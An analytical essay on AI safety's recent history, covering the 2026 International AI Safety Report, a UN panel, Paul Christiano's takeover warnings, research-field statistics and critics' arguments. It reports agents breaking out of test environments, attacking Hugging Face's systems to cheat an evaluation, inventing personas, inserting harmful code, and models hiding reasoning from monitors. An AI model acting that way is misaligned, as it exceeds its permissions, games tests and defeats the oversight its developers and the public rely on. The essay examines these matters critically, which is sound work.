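In November 2023 Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where Turing, Good and Michie had broken codes during the war. The attending governments commissioned a regular scientific report, and Bengio became its chair.

The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out on 3 February 2026. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) write that over 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content, with advisers nominated by 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The report found that AI had improved rapidly in mathematics, programming and autonomous operation, according to PR Newswire (2026). Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* notes that the report makes no policy recommendations. This probably makes it easier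 for so many governments to support the report, but it also means that their support doesn't commit them to any policy.

The United Nations has since set up its own 40-member scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its preliminary report of July 2026 covers seven themes, from farming to human rights, and loss of control over AI is a small part of it. The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* reports the panel's warning that governments which wait for complete certainty may act only after serious harm. The panel also called the institutions that could independently assess AI systems "embryonic".

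Some of those institutions already do practical work. Paul Christiano, who had worked on probabilistic logic with Yudkowsky's institute in 2013, was head of safety from 2024 to 2026 at the American government's main AI agency, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess it. Officials had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two of its models, citing national security and in particular hacking. Concern about hacking can lead a government to the same safeguards as concern about extinction, since a system that is good at breaking into computers is dangerous whoever or whatever directs it.

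### The alarm of 2026

In 2015 there was no known case of an AI system escaping its makers' control in any serious way. By August 2026 there were several, which Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists. During testing, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the company's internal systems and then into those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta each reported that agents had escaped from test environments. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions during its own cyber tests, most of them involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. Among other things, agents tried to invent online personas and to slip harmful code into open-source software.

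The agents at Hugging Face attacked another company's computers to try to cheat on an evaluation. This was reward hacking, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had illustrated with an imaginary cleaning robot. That August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic, usually the more cautious of the two in public, said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

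On 9 November Christiano gave the first of three Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where Hinton introduced him. He had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation two months earlier but was speaking for himself. He told the audience that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to the transcript in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, as people do today. He said a president who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the American army. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

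Christiano argues that companies train models by rewarding high scores, and that the models learn to cheat, lie and sometimes manipulate people to get them. When trainers penalise the cheating, a model may stop, or it may learn to cheat in ways they do not notice. He thought the Hugging Face attack had followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would. The two main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. These are large differences, because the missing traits are the ones the paperclip story predicts and sceptics doubt. The incident still refutes the older assurance that machines do only what their builders intend.

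His second argument was that companies want AI to do the work of their own researchers, and if it can, each improvement may hasten the next, as Good had guessed in the 1960s. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) describes his evidence. On a test made of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours, AI systems had acceptably completed fewer than 2 per cent a year before and about 40 per cent now. He also said that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous decade. Those results had raised his estimate of the likelihood of a sustained acceleration of AI research from an even chance to about two-thirds. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he saw no evidence that progress would slow in the next four years.

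"High" is vague, and Christiano said any number would be only a subjective opinion. In September he had estimated a 4 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15 per cent within three. In Toronto he said the chance would be something like a coin flip if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, but he did not expect them to. So a listener who took "high risk" to mean "probable" may have misunderstood him. But even 15 per cent is more than a million times the limit Price took from commercial aviation.

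Outsiders cannot check all of Christiano's evidence. He said that three researchers from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had spent weeks at Anthropic with private data and reached a similar conclusion, but could not publish the results. Etzioni had asked to see the evidence in 2015. There is much more of it eleven years later, but companies with a commercial interest in what it shows hold some of the most important evidence.

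On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* describes two main worries: that training by reward teaches advanced systems to get round their guardrails, and that the models increasingly hide their reasoning or give false explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some staff thought the problems were fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

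Axios had more than two dozen sources, which is plenty for a news report but far too few to show what most employees think. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the report did not name them, but they had seen systems that nobody outside the companies could test. In February, Axios' *AI+* (2026) had already described researchers at several AI companies who went further, either by going public with grave concerns or by resigning in protest. The main risk these people took was to their jobs, whereas someone who raised the subject in 2005 risked looking like a crank.

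The same Axios report mentioned that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In 2001, Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that built a Solar System's worth of computing hardware to work on the same problem. The real proof did not need that much hardware. This doesn't refute his scenario, which assumed an AI capable of building it, but it is evidence that an AI can be brilliant at mathematics without having that power.

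### Is the work still neglected?

The clearest figures on the size of the field come from Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, picked out candidates by keyword, and used a language model to identify which of those were about AI safety or AI ethics. They define ethics as research on fairness, accountability and present harm.

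| Papers, 2020 to 2025 | Number | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| Ethics only | 2,959 | 2.9% |
| Both | 609 | 0.6% |
| All AI papers collected | 102,329 | 100% |

About one paper in thirty-five was on safety alone. The count leaves out preprints and company websites, where a good deal of safety research appears. It also includes three specialist conferences on safety or ethics, which raises the share. Of the 9,634 people who wrote on safety alone, only 1,233 had more than one paper in the collection.

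"Safety" is a broad label here too. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) sorted 383 papers, nearly all peer-reviewed, into eight groups by the kind of risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled or damaged data. The smallest, "undesirable behaviour", included work on corrigibility and on agents that can change their own code. The survey's search ended in November 2023 and took in little from companies or internet forums, so that group has probably grown. Still, corrigibility, the problem Soares and his colleagues set out in 2014, fell in the group with the fewest journal and conference papers nine years later.

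Spending is harder to compare. In 2024 Yudkowsky's institute alone spent nearly four times as much as it and Bostrom's institute together had spent ten years earlier, though no longer mainly on research. Much of the technical work now happens inside the companies that build the models, where it is hard to separate from product development. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Roytburg and Miller mention critics who call some of this work "safetywashing".

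Whether 3 per cent is too little depends on how large the danger is. The field has grown so much that the donors' old argument, that almost any gift would fund untouched work, is now much weaker. But Bengio was right in 2024 that companies were investing far more in making AI capable than in learning to control it. The subject as a whole is no longer as neglected as it was in 2005, though its hardest part, how to correct a system that can foresee the correction, still gets only a small part of the 3 per cent.

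### Present harms and company interests

Many scholars who study the effects of AI think existential risk gets too much attention. In a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) found bold claims with little support. A considerable number of the papers tied the loss of control to machine consciousness or self-awareness, and few considered who owns the computers or who might regulate the owners. Their search terms would have missed a technical paper on reward hacking that never mentions extinction, so their criticism, though fair, applies to the speculative end of the subject.

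Bareis and colleagues also think that speculation draws resources away from harm that AI already does, such as the policing of vulnerable groups and the growing power of a few companies. As political examples, they note that the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament in September 2023, and that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft a California bill on catastrophic harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The governor rejected the bill in 2024. Roytburg and Miller call the claim that speculation diverts resources the distraction argument. In its strongest form, it holds that such speculation makes people whom AI is hurting now wait for justice until somebody has dealt with a danger that may never come.

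People had asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophe because it might distract from AI's present harms. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, published in July 2024, he replied that nobody asks campaigners to drop climate change for fear of hurting the discussion of child labour. The comparison is imperfect, because climate change and child labour seldom compete for the same officials' attention, while AI's present and future harms often do. He argued more convincingly that people worried about present harms and people worried about catastrophe both want public oversight of AI companies, and that opponents of any regulation gain when the two groups quarrel.

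In published research, safety has not crowded out ethics, since Roytburg and Miller found almost equal numbers of papers on each. But researchers in the two fields rarely work together. More than 80 per cent of collaborations are within one field, and 5 per cent of papers account for over 85 per cent of the links between the two. Critics mostly worry that safety takes ministers' time and newspaper space away from ethics, and nobody has comparable figures for those. In 2015, Bostrom had feared that ethics would crowd out safety.

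The Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the statement was a marketing ploy. The suspicion is reasonable, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful, talk of the distant future can draw attention away from current lawsuits, and strict rules may suit large companies that can afford to follow them. The heads of three leading laboratories signed the statement and continued to build what they had warned about. Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on AI's present harms, objected to hearing of the danger from the people who had put billions of dollars into the technology. Safety organisations also have an interest, since urgency helps them raise money.

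Commercial interest may well explain what some executives say. It explains Hinton much less well, since he left Google before he campaigned, and it doesn't fit employees who speak anonymously because they think their managers will put profit first. Meta's leaders had the same commercial reasons to sign and did not. The worry is also older than the industry. Wiener raised it in 1960, when he had no product to sell. A company's interest matters most in what it proposes to do about the danger, and readers have good reason to be suspicious of those proposals.

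### The transhumanist inheritance

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the concern to a group of movements they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now. They are right about the origins, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky had both been Extropians, and effective altruists later paid for much of the research.

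In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) shows how such origins could bias the work as well as its reputation. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covers both extinction and any permanent failure to reach technological maturity. A nuclear holocaust would count, and so would a fair and sustainable society that stopped developing new technology. Someone who does not hope for a transhuman future has no reason to put those two outcomes in one category, or to accept calculations that do.

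That is a strong objection to the definition, but the 2023 statement avoids it by mentioning only extinction. Someone who finds transhumanism absurd can still want people to go on living. Bengio was motivated by concern for his young grandchild. He also rejected the comparison with Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake makes even a tiny probability decisive. He pointed out that a typical AI researcher gives a probability of 5 per cent, which is not tiny, and said that one need not treat the loss as infinite to take precautions. Critics of the surveys have shown that the 5 per cent figure is uncertain, but his argument would still hold if the true figure were 1 per cent.

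Grba's second objection is weaker. He sees no reason why software with a fixed goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom and Omohundro describe control only as a means to other goals. The question is whether control will help real systems achieve their goals.

### A normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the view that AI is a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. Such technologies change the world a great deal, but over decades, because firms, hospitals and courts are slow to reorganise around an invention. On this view, people will have time to find and fix faults, and familiar safeguards such as audits, access limits, security and liability are the right ones. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who expect a superintelligence to escape everyone's control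 within a few months.

The history of AI strongly supports this view. The founders' forecasts failed, expert systems disappointed their buyers, and robots still lag well behind language models. The incidents of 2026 can also be read in its favour. Agents got out of test environments partly because people had built those environments badly, and better computer security would help whether or not the agents had dangerous aims.

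But slow adoption protects people only from systems that must be adopted before they can do harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, without any hospital or court having to adopt them first. The acceleration that Christiano fears would happen inside a few companies that are eager to use their own models and can reorganise quickly. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether AI can soon do AI research with little human help. The normal-technology view is probably right about the next decade if it can't. But if AI can do this research, it could be used to build better AI, and the comparison with electricity no longer holds.

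### Two histories of AI safety

This report has so far followed a common account, in which transhumanists and philosophers raised the problem and computer scientists later took it over. Roytburg and Miller write that AI safety began with thinkers like Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned their concerns into a technical programme. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh instead describe research on safe AI as the latest extension of older engineering methods. In their account, engineers learned to keep aircraft from breaking up, medicines from poisoning people and networks from letting intruders in, and each new technology extended those methods.

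They support this by analysing which words occur together in the 383 papers they examined. The words fall into four clusters. The largest is about people and society, including trust and accountability. The second is about keeping a learning agent within limits, and resembles control theory, the mathematics used to keep an aeroplane stable. The third is about accuracy when data are noisy, a common concern in reliability engineering, and the fourth is about attacks, which belong to computer security. They fear that if the field is known only for its concern with extinction, researchers who care about safety for other reasons will be put off, and people who doubt the extreme scenarios will resist sensible precautions.

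Their search method partly explains this result. They began with AI papers that had a word starting with "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords, and robustness has long been an engineering term. They also left out the forums where Yudkowsky's circle published. But some safety work does have older, independent roots. Weld and Etzioni's 1994 planner predates the Singularity Institute, as do decades of software verification. Kasirzadeh's view of the history does not mean she dismisses the danger, since she signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

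Each history is right about something different. Most of the methods that safety researchers use came from engineering and statistics, but the question of how to correct a machine more capable than its makers did not. Reliability engineering assumes that the thing being tested, such as a bridge, won't perform better because it is being tested. Wiener and Good saw that a sufficiently capable machine might violate that assumption, and for about fifteen years hardly anyone except the Singularity Institute and Bostrom's circle worked on what to do if one did. AI scientists in 2005 were neglecting that question, though many of them did useful work on whether programs were reliable.

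In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whatever its intellectual origins. Work on bias, surveillance and misinformation would then count as AI safety as much as work on preventing an AI takeover, and the experts whom governments consult would include people who study each of these problems. They reject both the restriction to future catastrophe and the idea that safety is a branch of engineering, because many harms come from how people use systems that work as designed. Their definition would end some pointless arguments over the name. It would also make the field look much larger without adding to the few people who study how to control AI, so a government that wanted to know whether that problem was getting enough attention would have to count those researchers separately.
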